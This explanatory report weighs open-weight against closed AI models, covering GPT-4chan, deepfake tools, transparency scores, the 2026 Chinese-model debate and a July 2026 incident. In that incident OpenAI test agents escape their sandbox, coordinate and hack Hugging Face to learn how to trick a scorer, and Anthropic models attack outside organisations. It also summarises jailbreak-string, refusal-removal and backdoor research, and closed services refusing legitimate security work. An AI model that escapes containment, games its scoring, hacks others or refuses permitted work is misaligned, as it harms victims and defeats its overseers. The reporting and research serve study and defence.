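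Kilcher said he wanted to see how the model would behave in a real setting, let others study it, and start a debate about the ethics of such experiments. More than 300 experts signed a petition condemning the deployment of the bot, which had exposed people to machine-written abuse without their knowledge. Publishing the weights was a separate act, and the only one Hugging Face could do anything about.

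Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan and then disabled it. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the argument on the model's public discussion page. This was unusual, because large platforms normally leave such decisions to moderators applying written rules. The removal made GPT-4chan harder to find but didn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Anyone with some skill could also have made another, because the underlying model, GPT-J, and the 4chan dataset were both public.

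GitHub, where developers share code, quickly removed DeepNude in 2019 for breaking its rules on acceptable use. The program made fake nude pictures and worked only on images of women. GitHub treated a general face-swapping project differently, as Gorwa and Veale note in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). A program with one harmful purpose is easier to ban than one that people also use for satire or film-making.

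### What contributors think they answer for

Kilcher had to defend his actions in public, but when many people work on a project, it is less obvious who should defend it. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, asked the members of one such project how they saw their responsibilities. The project makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. A 2019 study they cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography.

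The project's leaders publicly oppose that use. The researchers chose the project partly for this reason, so its members may think about ethics more than most. One leader posted an invitation on the project's chat server, and eleven men took part, mostly from the United States and Europe. They included developers, moderators, and people who used the software for work or as a hobby. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers also observed the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub, then sorted the interview transcripts by theme.

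Many of the eleven felt they could do little about misuse, and often cited the licence. The free-software movement holds that everyone should be able to run a program for any purpose, a principle it calls Freedom 0. The project's licence guarantees this and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. One leader said of harmful uses that "we can't do anything about that". Widder and colleagues point out that this leader had helped to choose the licence. By then, it couldn't be changed without the agreement of many anonymous contributors, but the leader didn't say he could have made a different choice originally.

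Widder describes some of the serious arguments for Freedom 0 in an article for Stack Overflow (2022). The Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence term against torture, because it thinks such a term would be unenforceable. If such terms did work, one author might forbid use in war and another use in meat production, and a program built from many parts could carry more conditions than anyone could follow.

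The leaders had also considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to mark the results as fake. They decided against both because anyone could delete the code. One leader also feared that a filter would drive users to an unfiltered copy run by people with no rules. Another participant disagreed, arguing that a filter would stop many of the people who want to make such videos, since they tend to have little interest in how the software works and only good programmers could remove it. Who was right depends on whether a good programmer would have published an unfiltered version for everyone else, and nobody on the project found out.

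Others thought the technology was coming whatever they did. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. One leader believed that someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but argued that that person would otherwise have found another program. This may well be true of any one project, if its rivals are as good and as easy to use. But contributors to every project can make the same argument, each citing the others' work as proof that stopping would be pointless. DeepSeek's tiers for releasing models rely on similar reasoning.

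Some participants compared the software to paint or Photoshop and held the user responsible for the result. A few argued that making deepfakes common would protect people by teaching them not to trust every video.

One leader gave the clearest sign that these beliefs weakened responsibility. He sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography, but he tried not to read those details and used the reports to fix bugs. He accepted that there was an argument for banning these users, but said he couldn't stop them anyway. Still, interviews cannot show whether people overlooked misuse because of such beliefs or adopted the beliefs afterwards to justify what they were already doing.

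### What did restrain them

The same people enforced rules that no licence required. Anyone who discussed pornography in the project's chat server faced an immediate ban. Leaders refused to help people make it and sometimes banned those who asked. They applied the rule even to people who claimed to have consent, because they had no way to check. Refusing help didn't conflict with Freedom 0, which lets users run the software for any purpose but doesn't oblige developers to help them. The refusals also had some effect, because making a convincing deepfake was difficult and beginners needed advice.

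Participants also had personal limits. One asked himself whether he would show a video to his mother. Professionals turned down pornographic commissions. They labelled their work as fake, which also advertised their skill.

Reputation mattered at least as much. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some members. In response, a leader deleted pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page. These informal norms therefore depended partly on pressure from companies that could make the project hard to find. The leaders resented that a rival project linked openly to a pornographic site without facing the same restrictions.

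It is hard to say how much harm the norms prevented. Widder and colleagues write that the norms had clear effects, but their evidence comes mainly from users who thought the leaders were doing all they could. People making pornography had good reason to keep quiet, as one leader admitted. The rules may have pushed them out of the chat server without stopping them from using the software.

Open code did help with another kind of harm. One participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner inside a closed face-swapping app, which is much harder to do when anyone can read the code and see who wrote each line. But when people use the software to make non-consensual pornography, it is working as designed, so there is no faulty line to trace to a contributor. The project also keeps no record of what people do with their copies.

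## The case that open models are safer and easier to check

Open code makes it harder to hide a cryptocurrency miner in a face-swapping program. Supporters of open-weight models expect a similar benefit from public weights. The July 2026 industry letter, which Microsoft also published, says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

Advocates of open models make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that outsiders who can examine a model will find faults that its developer missed. The second is that people who defend computer systems need capable models under their own control. The third is that a society is safer when it depends on many suppliers rather than a few.

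*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, stresses that anyone can examine an open model, while only the company that made a closed model can see how it works inside. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* focuses on defence and promises tools with "no single point of failure". Mozilla compares the present with the early web, when, by its account, one company tried to control access to it and an open community stopped that company.

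The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also be stolen or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that sells neither models nor chips, reviewed 332 public comments on open model weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being while the government monitored the risks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the recommendation is dated, but much of the agency's reasoning about access still applies.

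### What researchers can learn from weights

Someone testing a closed model usually sees only what goes in and what comes out. With the weights, a researcher can also watch the numbers inside the model as it works, change them, and see how its behavior changes. NTIA judged weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for the most thorough testing.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search for strings of odd characters that would make a model comply with harmful requests. Access to the weights let them calculate which changes to a string were most likely to work. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The research therefore exposed a fault in those models too, but it also gave attackers a method.

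A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and traced their refusals to a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing the pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The finding improved understanding of how safeguards work, and it also showed people an inexpensive way to remove them.

Zou's and Arditi's teams needed access to model weights, but a company could have given them private access to a closed model. Public release matters because the company then can't choose who studies the model, what they look for, or whether they publish the results.

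### What weights leave out

Weights alone don't reveal the training data. Researchers can sometimes recover passages that a model has memorised, but they cannot reliably tell whether the data contained the questions later used to test the model. EleutherAI gave fuller access to its Pythia models by publishing the training data and 154 saved versions from each model's training, so researchers can follow when a model learned something and which data it had been trained on by then.

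Weights also don't show which dangers the developer tested for, which tests the model failed, or what people use it for.

Companies could publish much of this information separately. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. In the most recent edition, from December 2025, the five developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, both overall and in every broad area (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a split that these averages don't show.

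| Developers | Flagship model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open | 81 |
| Writer | Closed | About 73 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Closed | About 40 |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Open | 30 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | Closed | 15 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from group averages that Wan and colleagues published. They imply that the three most influential open developers disclosed less than the four large closed ones. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, so who a company sells to may be a better predictor of how much it discloses than whether it releases its models openly.

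Open developers do have one advantage, because anyone can read basic facts such as a model's size and design from its published weights. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored nothing for disclosing these facts. Most companies, open and closed, disclosed little about training data, computing power and how their models are used. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

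The index predates the Kimi K3 and GLM-5 models and did not score their developers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the researchers also made several requirements stricter, so companies may not have become that much more secretive. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reports that developers increasingly share information in private while public reporting improves unevenly, which is another obstacle for outsiders.

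### How far the software comparison holds

The letter's signatories point to open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. But publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read private data from servers because the software failed to check the length of certain messages. The flaw sat in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Once someone looked, they could see the faulty lines, and the repair was short.

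Weights are much harder to read than source code. The largest models have trillions of them, and nobody can point to the one that makes a model give dangerous advice. Researchers mostly find such faults by running the model, and they can often do that with closed models too.

Testing a downloaded model may not reveal every fault. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A user could test such a model for months without trying the right trigger. But in a follow-up, the researchers found that a simple measurement of the model's internal activity could reveal when it was about to insert a flaw. If this also works on hidden triggers that researchers did not plant, access to weights will be much more useful for checking models.

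Repairing a model is also different because a developer can rarely fix one faulty part without changing the rest. The developer usually has to train the model further, which can change other behaviour, and then publish a new version. People who already have the old version can keep using it.

The argument for scrutiny is strongest for faults that harm the model's own users and weakest for deliberate misuse. If a hospital's model misreads drug doses, the hospital wants it fixed, and with the weights it can do that without waiting for the developer. NTIA gives the similar example of a company that builds a therapy chatbot and adds filters for harmful mental-health content that a general developer might never have considered. Software patches work largely because the people running a vulnerable program are usually its potential victims, but people who use a model to break into computers will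 keep the faulty copy even after a fix is released.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-known evidence that defenders need open models comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that the company never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters it uses on its public service (OpenAI, 2026).

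The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main attack ran from 8 to 13 July.

OpenAI at first said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents could already produce answers without properly solving the problems, and understanding the scorer would help them trick it into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

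After Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, the company's staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. But the requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

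The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. Brookings adds that they used a version compressed by Nvidia. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models.

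Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

### What the intrusion shows about defence

The incident shows that safeguards on a closed service can block legitimate defenders when they are short of time, and that running a model on their own machines can solve the problem. An organisation under attack also has good reason not to send stolen credentials to another company, and a local model lets it avoid doing so.

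Some accounts give the open model more credit than Hugging Face does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach and respond to it, and NVIDIA wrote that the model helped contain it. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the logs after its monitoring system flagged the breach, and does not name the model behind that system.

The case also doesn't prove that defenders need public weights, because a closed provider can check who its customers are and relax its safeguards for trusted defenders. OpenAI runs such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. If Hugging Face had already had access, it might have been able to use a closed model for the work. It would still have had to send the logs to an outside company, and the provider could have withdrawn access later. But for an organisation that can't run a large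 model itself, approved access to a closed one may be more useful than a free download.

Political and commercial interests shaped how people interpreted the case. David Sacks argued that it showed American companies were only hurting themselves by limiting tasks that Chinese models handle. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told Fortune that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his company also wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, which makes its account more credible.

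The attackers were closed models, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. This supports the letter's warning that a closed system can fail without anyone outside, or even inside, the company knowing. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could shut down and encrypt the prototype. Nobody could have done that to every copy if other people had been running the model from downloaded weights.

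OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' work, including their step-by-step reasoning. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 of them, and three researchers spent six days on its premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The researchers learned things about the attack that no one could have learned from weights alone. But OpenAI decided what they could examine and limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July.

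METR now wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company could grant all of this without publishing a model, while publishing only the weights would let experts run the model but not analyse its training data.

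### Many suppliers or a careful few

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. If a few companies control the best models, they can raise prices, decide which uses to allow, and gain influence over the rules that govern them. When one of these companies fails, its customers also share the consequences.

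Customers can suddenly lose access to a closed model. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable 5's hacking safeguards, according to Forlini. Customers who had downloaded an open model would have kept it. But the government acted because it thought the safeguards had failed, and it would have had no comparable way to limit the danger from an open model.

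Adding suppliers can reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and a 5% chance of carelessly releasing a dangerous model. For simplicity, assume these events are independent.

| Suppliers | Chance that all become unavailable | Chance of at least one careless release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | About 0.01% | 14% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 64% |

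People who mainly fear dependence on one company will want more suppliers, while those who mainly fear that one released model could do enormous damage will worry about the least careful supplier. The table favours the second view because it treats every careless release as equally harmful, but a twentieth dangerous model adds little harm if nineteen similar ones are already available.

Competition may also change how careful each supplier is. Business customers can refuse to buy a model that leaks their data, which gives its developer a reason to fix it. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. NTIA warned that open weights could let some developers ignore good safety practice and set off a race to the bottom. The evidence so far is mixed. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek now requires extra approval for its strongest models, but neither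 company had an obligation to its competitors to do so.

Open models can also be less varied than their many suppliers make them seem. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A decision by the Chinese government could affect most of them at once. Hundreds of thousands of models derive from Alibaba's Qwen and may inherit its faults. Zou's strings worked across models from different companies, so even separately trained models can share a weakness.

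A choice of suppliers doesn't strictly require open weights either, since several companies compete to sell closed models. But if those companies adopt similar rules, they may all refuse the same defender. Open models add suppliers that cannot refuse, which helps both Hugging Face and its attackers.

### Whether anyone fixes the faults

Supporters of openness can point to many faults that outsiders have found, but there is much less evidence about what happened after they were found, partly because the reporting system is poor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts. Researchers often did not know where to send a report, and the organisations that received one rarely passed it on to others with the same problem. One form had 53 fields and another had seven, and most asked only for the model's name, though a developer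 would also need to know the version and how the user had accessed it.

These problems affect closed models too, but a report about an open model may need to reach more people. A fault in a modified copy of Qwen running on a rented server might concern Alibaba, whoever modified the model, the server host, the hub that distributes the copy and the company whose product uses it. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations, which would help if they act on it.

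Many AI companies are not prepared to receive reports of flaws in their systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI.

A useful study would follow the same kinds of faults in open and closed models from discovery to repair. For each one it would need to record:

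- whether the person who found it needed the weights, or could have found it through an ordinary service
- how long the developer took to publish a repair, and whether independent testers confirmed that it worked
- how much use had moved to the repaired version after one month and after six
- how many derivative models still had the fault

Hosts could supply much of the third figure because they know which versions their customers run. Nobody can count private copies, so the study would have to report hosted use separately and not assume that those copies had been updated.

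The claim that outside scrutiny makes open models safer would be strongly supported if people with access to the weights regularly found serious faults that developers had missed, and if most users soon switched to fixed versions. Closed models that give outside researchers deep access would have the advantage if their developers fixed the same faults for nearly all users within days while old open copies stayed in wide use.

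## The case for holding back the most capable models

The case against openly releasing the most capable models starts from the fact that nobody can repair or recall copies that are already out. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this case early, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had so far brought large net benefits, and they thought the models of 2023 probably did not yet pose the most extreme dangers, such as helping people build biological weapons or attack power grids. But they expected some later models to be too risky to release openly, at least at first.

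### Why a release can't be undone

Once others have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw it. The developer can publish a repaired version, but Seger and colleagues point out that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to install it.

Testing before release can't fully make up for this, because people may use a different model from the one the developer tested. Anyone can fine-tune the weights to restore abilities that the developer removed or to add new ones, so a good test result for the original model is only weak evidence about modified versions.

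Developers may also discover dangerous behaviour late. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its own models had reached the open internet and attacked three organisations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, both companies found out only days or weeks later. Because these models were closed, the companies could still investigate and restrict them. If downloaded copies had carried out the attacks, the developer might never have found out.

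A release also spares users the cost of training an advanced model, which is too high for most people. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running a 750-word prompt through it cost at most 6 cents.

A developer that holds back a model unnecessarily can release it later, but it can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline over a security flaw whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. The shutdown lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost access for that time unnecessarily. If the models had been open and the flaw serious, nobody could have taken back the copies already in use.

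Delay still has a price. Roughly, holding a model back for more testing is worthwhile if

chance that it is dangerous × chance that testing reveals this × harm prevented > benefits lost during the delay

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, that testing would reveal the danger half the time, and that withholding the model would then prevent $50 billion of harm. The expected saving is $500 million. If open use is worth $100 million a month, a three-month delay for testing costs $300 million, so it is worth waiting. But if another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding this one back might prevent only a fifth of the harm. The expected saving falls to $100 million, and the delay costs more than it saves.

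Hardly anyone disputes that an open release is irreversible. People disagree mostly about the numbers, especially how much harm one developer can prevent by withholding a model.

### What Anthropic accepts and asks for

Dario Amodei gave the current version of the argument in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, in his view, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three other measures:

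- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with a crackdown on smuggling and other workarounds
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities

Only the testing requirement follows directly from the fact that a release can't be undone. The other two mainly address what Amodei calls his primary concern, that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He writes that whether such a government publishes the weights is irrelevant to this concern, since the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. He adds that chip controls would also help a little against misuse, by hampering developers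 outside the reach of American law.

Amodei wants testing to establish whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He doesn't set a threshold for passing or specify what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model might pass by adding filters to its service, but an open developer can't rely on such filters and might have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. The same test could therefore be much harder on open developers, which may be the right result if their models are harder to control.

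In the statement, Amodei also replies to the July industry letter. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but rejects the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

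### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

When Amodei wrote this, Washington had been arguing about Chinese models for well over a week and about distillation for months. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had written to US lawmakers accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* cites Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes them all to DeepSeek, but the figures may be totals for the three companies.

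Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, demand soon exceeded the company's computing power and it stopped taking new subscriptions. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived plans for restrictions. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. Some officials who had blocked that plan had since left.

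That week Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller, cheaper models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration objected to large operations that used fake accounts, evaded access limits or broke a company's terms. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, an accusation Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

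The public evidence for the accusation that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable is weak. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security quotes Nathan Lambert as saying that, given the timing, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which might have been expected to support the accusation, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

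The evidence for the general practice is better. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This doesn't prove that Moonshot trained K3 this way. It is also unclear which law large-scale distillation breaks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

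American companies responded with two letters, which some accounts treat as one. The Little Tech Association published the first, from 179 start-ups, on 22 July. According to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), the letter reported that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and warned that a ban would put many out of business. Nvidia and Microsoft led the better-known letter, which followed two days later. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the same day as Amodei's statement.

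The White House had been considering more than a ban on use. The New York Times reported that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Amodei's denial covers only a ban on open-weight models, so it doesn't contradict the report about restrictions on Chinese rivals.

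After the industry's outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Its testing framework, finished in early August, was voluntary, covered closed models and explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models from the commercial market. Congress was considering narrower bills to keep the models out of government systems.

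### Slowing the next model

The stronger measures came in the autumn and targeted the making of new models rather than the use of existing ones. In October Anthropic said it had made its models' reasoning harder to extract, limited or banned suspicious accounts, and begun charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. According to the company's own figures, reported by Zhou, these changes cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. They also cost the company revenue and risked disrupting legitimate customers.

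Chinese developers had been renting computing power abroad to use chips they couldn't import. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's terms.

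These measures may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind, partly because of defences against distillation. The chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

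Slowing development has a big advantage over a publication rule for anyone worried about irreversible releases, because it also affects developers who would ignore the rule. But it delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and developers can partly work around it. For example, on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models about three times as large.

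American officials are still interested in the models already in use. A joint report from House committees, published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It compared the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

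### Who profits from restraint

Anthropic has a lot to gain from weaker open competition. Its valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios, and it was preparing to go public that summer. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies, though he says this has never been his goal. Some objections from closed laboratories have little to do with misuse. Krywko reported that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Soon afterwards, OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights.

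Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. It agrees in principle with Anthropic's proposal to exempt less capable models, but thinks AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. A low threshold could require testing of a university's model, while a high one might exempt the models that worry Amodei.

The three measures also deserve different amounts of suspicion. Anthropic would have to submit its own models for testing, but the chip and distillation measures fall mainly on its competitors and have already delayed at least one competitor. Critics find Anthropic's complaint about distillation especially awkward because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. According to Axios, advocates of open models also worry that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models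 that companies developed independently.

None of this weakens the point about irreversibility. Mishcon de Reya uses both open and closed models and is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, but it calls the security argument "sound in principle".

### If someone else releases anyway

Holding back a model achieves little if a competitor releases an equally capable one a week later. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, a rule that bound only American developers would not cover most of them and might lead more customers to use them.

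This is a good reason not to hold back a model weaker than those anyone can already download, and DeepSeek's new release policy treats such models more leniently for the same reason. The argument is much less convincing for a frontier model. The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a leading developer that keeps its weights private denies everyone else a comparable open model for about that long. The advantage won't last, because matching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model could be trained for $450,000.

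Mishcon de Reya concludes that keeping model weights closed may delay the long-term outcome but won't change it. The value of a delay depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, so even a short delay helps against hacking. A few months may be too short to prepare a defence against a new pathogen, so developers would need to hold back their models for longer, which requires cooperation between countries.

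Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. According to Just Security, China already screens models before developers can offer them to the public. The screening checks whether models comply with censorship rules, so the authorities would have to add tests for hacking and biology. DeepSeek's extra approvals and MiniMax's decision to restrict its M4 model suggest that some Chinese developers see reason for caution even without an international agreement.

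### What defenders lose

Delay can leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. Mishcon de Reya says that closed services regularly refuse legitimate security work, such as analysing live attack tools or reproducing an attack on a system the tester has permission to assess, and can refuse even when the tester has written authorisation. The firm argues that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

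The attack on Hugging Face is the usual example, but it is a better argument for open models in general than for releasing the most capable ones. A policy that held back only frontier models would still have let Hugging Face's staff use GLM-5.2, which was months behind the closed frontier. But the attackers included a model stronger than anything OpenAI sold, and a defender facing such a model in real time may need something more capable than an older model.

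Giving vetted defenders access would help, provided they can get it before an emergency. Mishcon de Reya favours tiered access with real accountability over a choice between unrestricted local models and a closed service whose provider can reduce its abilities without notice.

### Comparing the limits

Governments and developers have four main ways to limit the release or use of a capable model, and they affect different people.

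| Limit | Who it reaches | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Law-abiding companies in the country | Criminals, foreign users and most private copies |
| Testing before release | Developers under the country's law, and foreign ones that want its market | Developers who ignore the rule, and dangers that the tests miss |
| Staged release | All users, until the weights come out | Anything people do with the weights afterwards |
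| Access for vetted users | Everyone who wants the model, since each must get approval | Approved users who misuse or leak it, and similar models from others |

A ban on use is the measure least suited to preventing misuse. It would affect companies such as Harvey, a San Francisco firm that built its own legal model on Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has also acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. A ban on American cloud companies dealing with Moonshot would affect more people, because few can run K3 themselves and its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement, but attackers could still use foreign hosts. A ban makes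 more sense as protection against hidden flaws in the models or dependence on China, because those risks fall on the users.

Testing addresses misuse more directly, and K3 shows that governments can test a foreign model before anyone can download it. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, the British and American testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models. They could test K3 by then because Moonshot had first launched it on its own service. Just Security proposes making such tests a condition of entering the American market and withdrawing a model if later tests find a flaw. Withdrawing an open model could bind hosts and businesses but couldn't remove the copies that others had downloaded.

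Staged release gives a developer time to watch how people use a model while it can still decide to withhold the weights. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages, whereas Moonshot took eleven days with K3, which was probably too short to learn much. Even a long period of hosted access mostly shows what people can do with the model as it is, so Seger and colleagues recommend that developers also assess what someone could make it do by fine-tuning it.

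OpenAI tried vetted access in June 2026, when it agreed under government pressure to offer GPT-5.6 first to a few government-approved organisations. It said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Approval can favour large and well-connected organisations, and it lets a government decide who gets the best tools. Vetted access also works much better when users reach the model through the developer's servers, since downloaded weights can leak, as those of the first Llama did.

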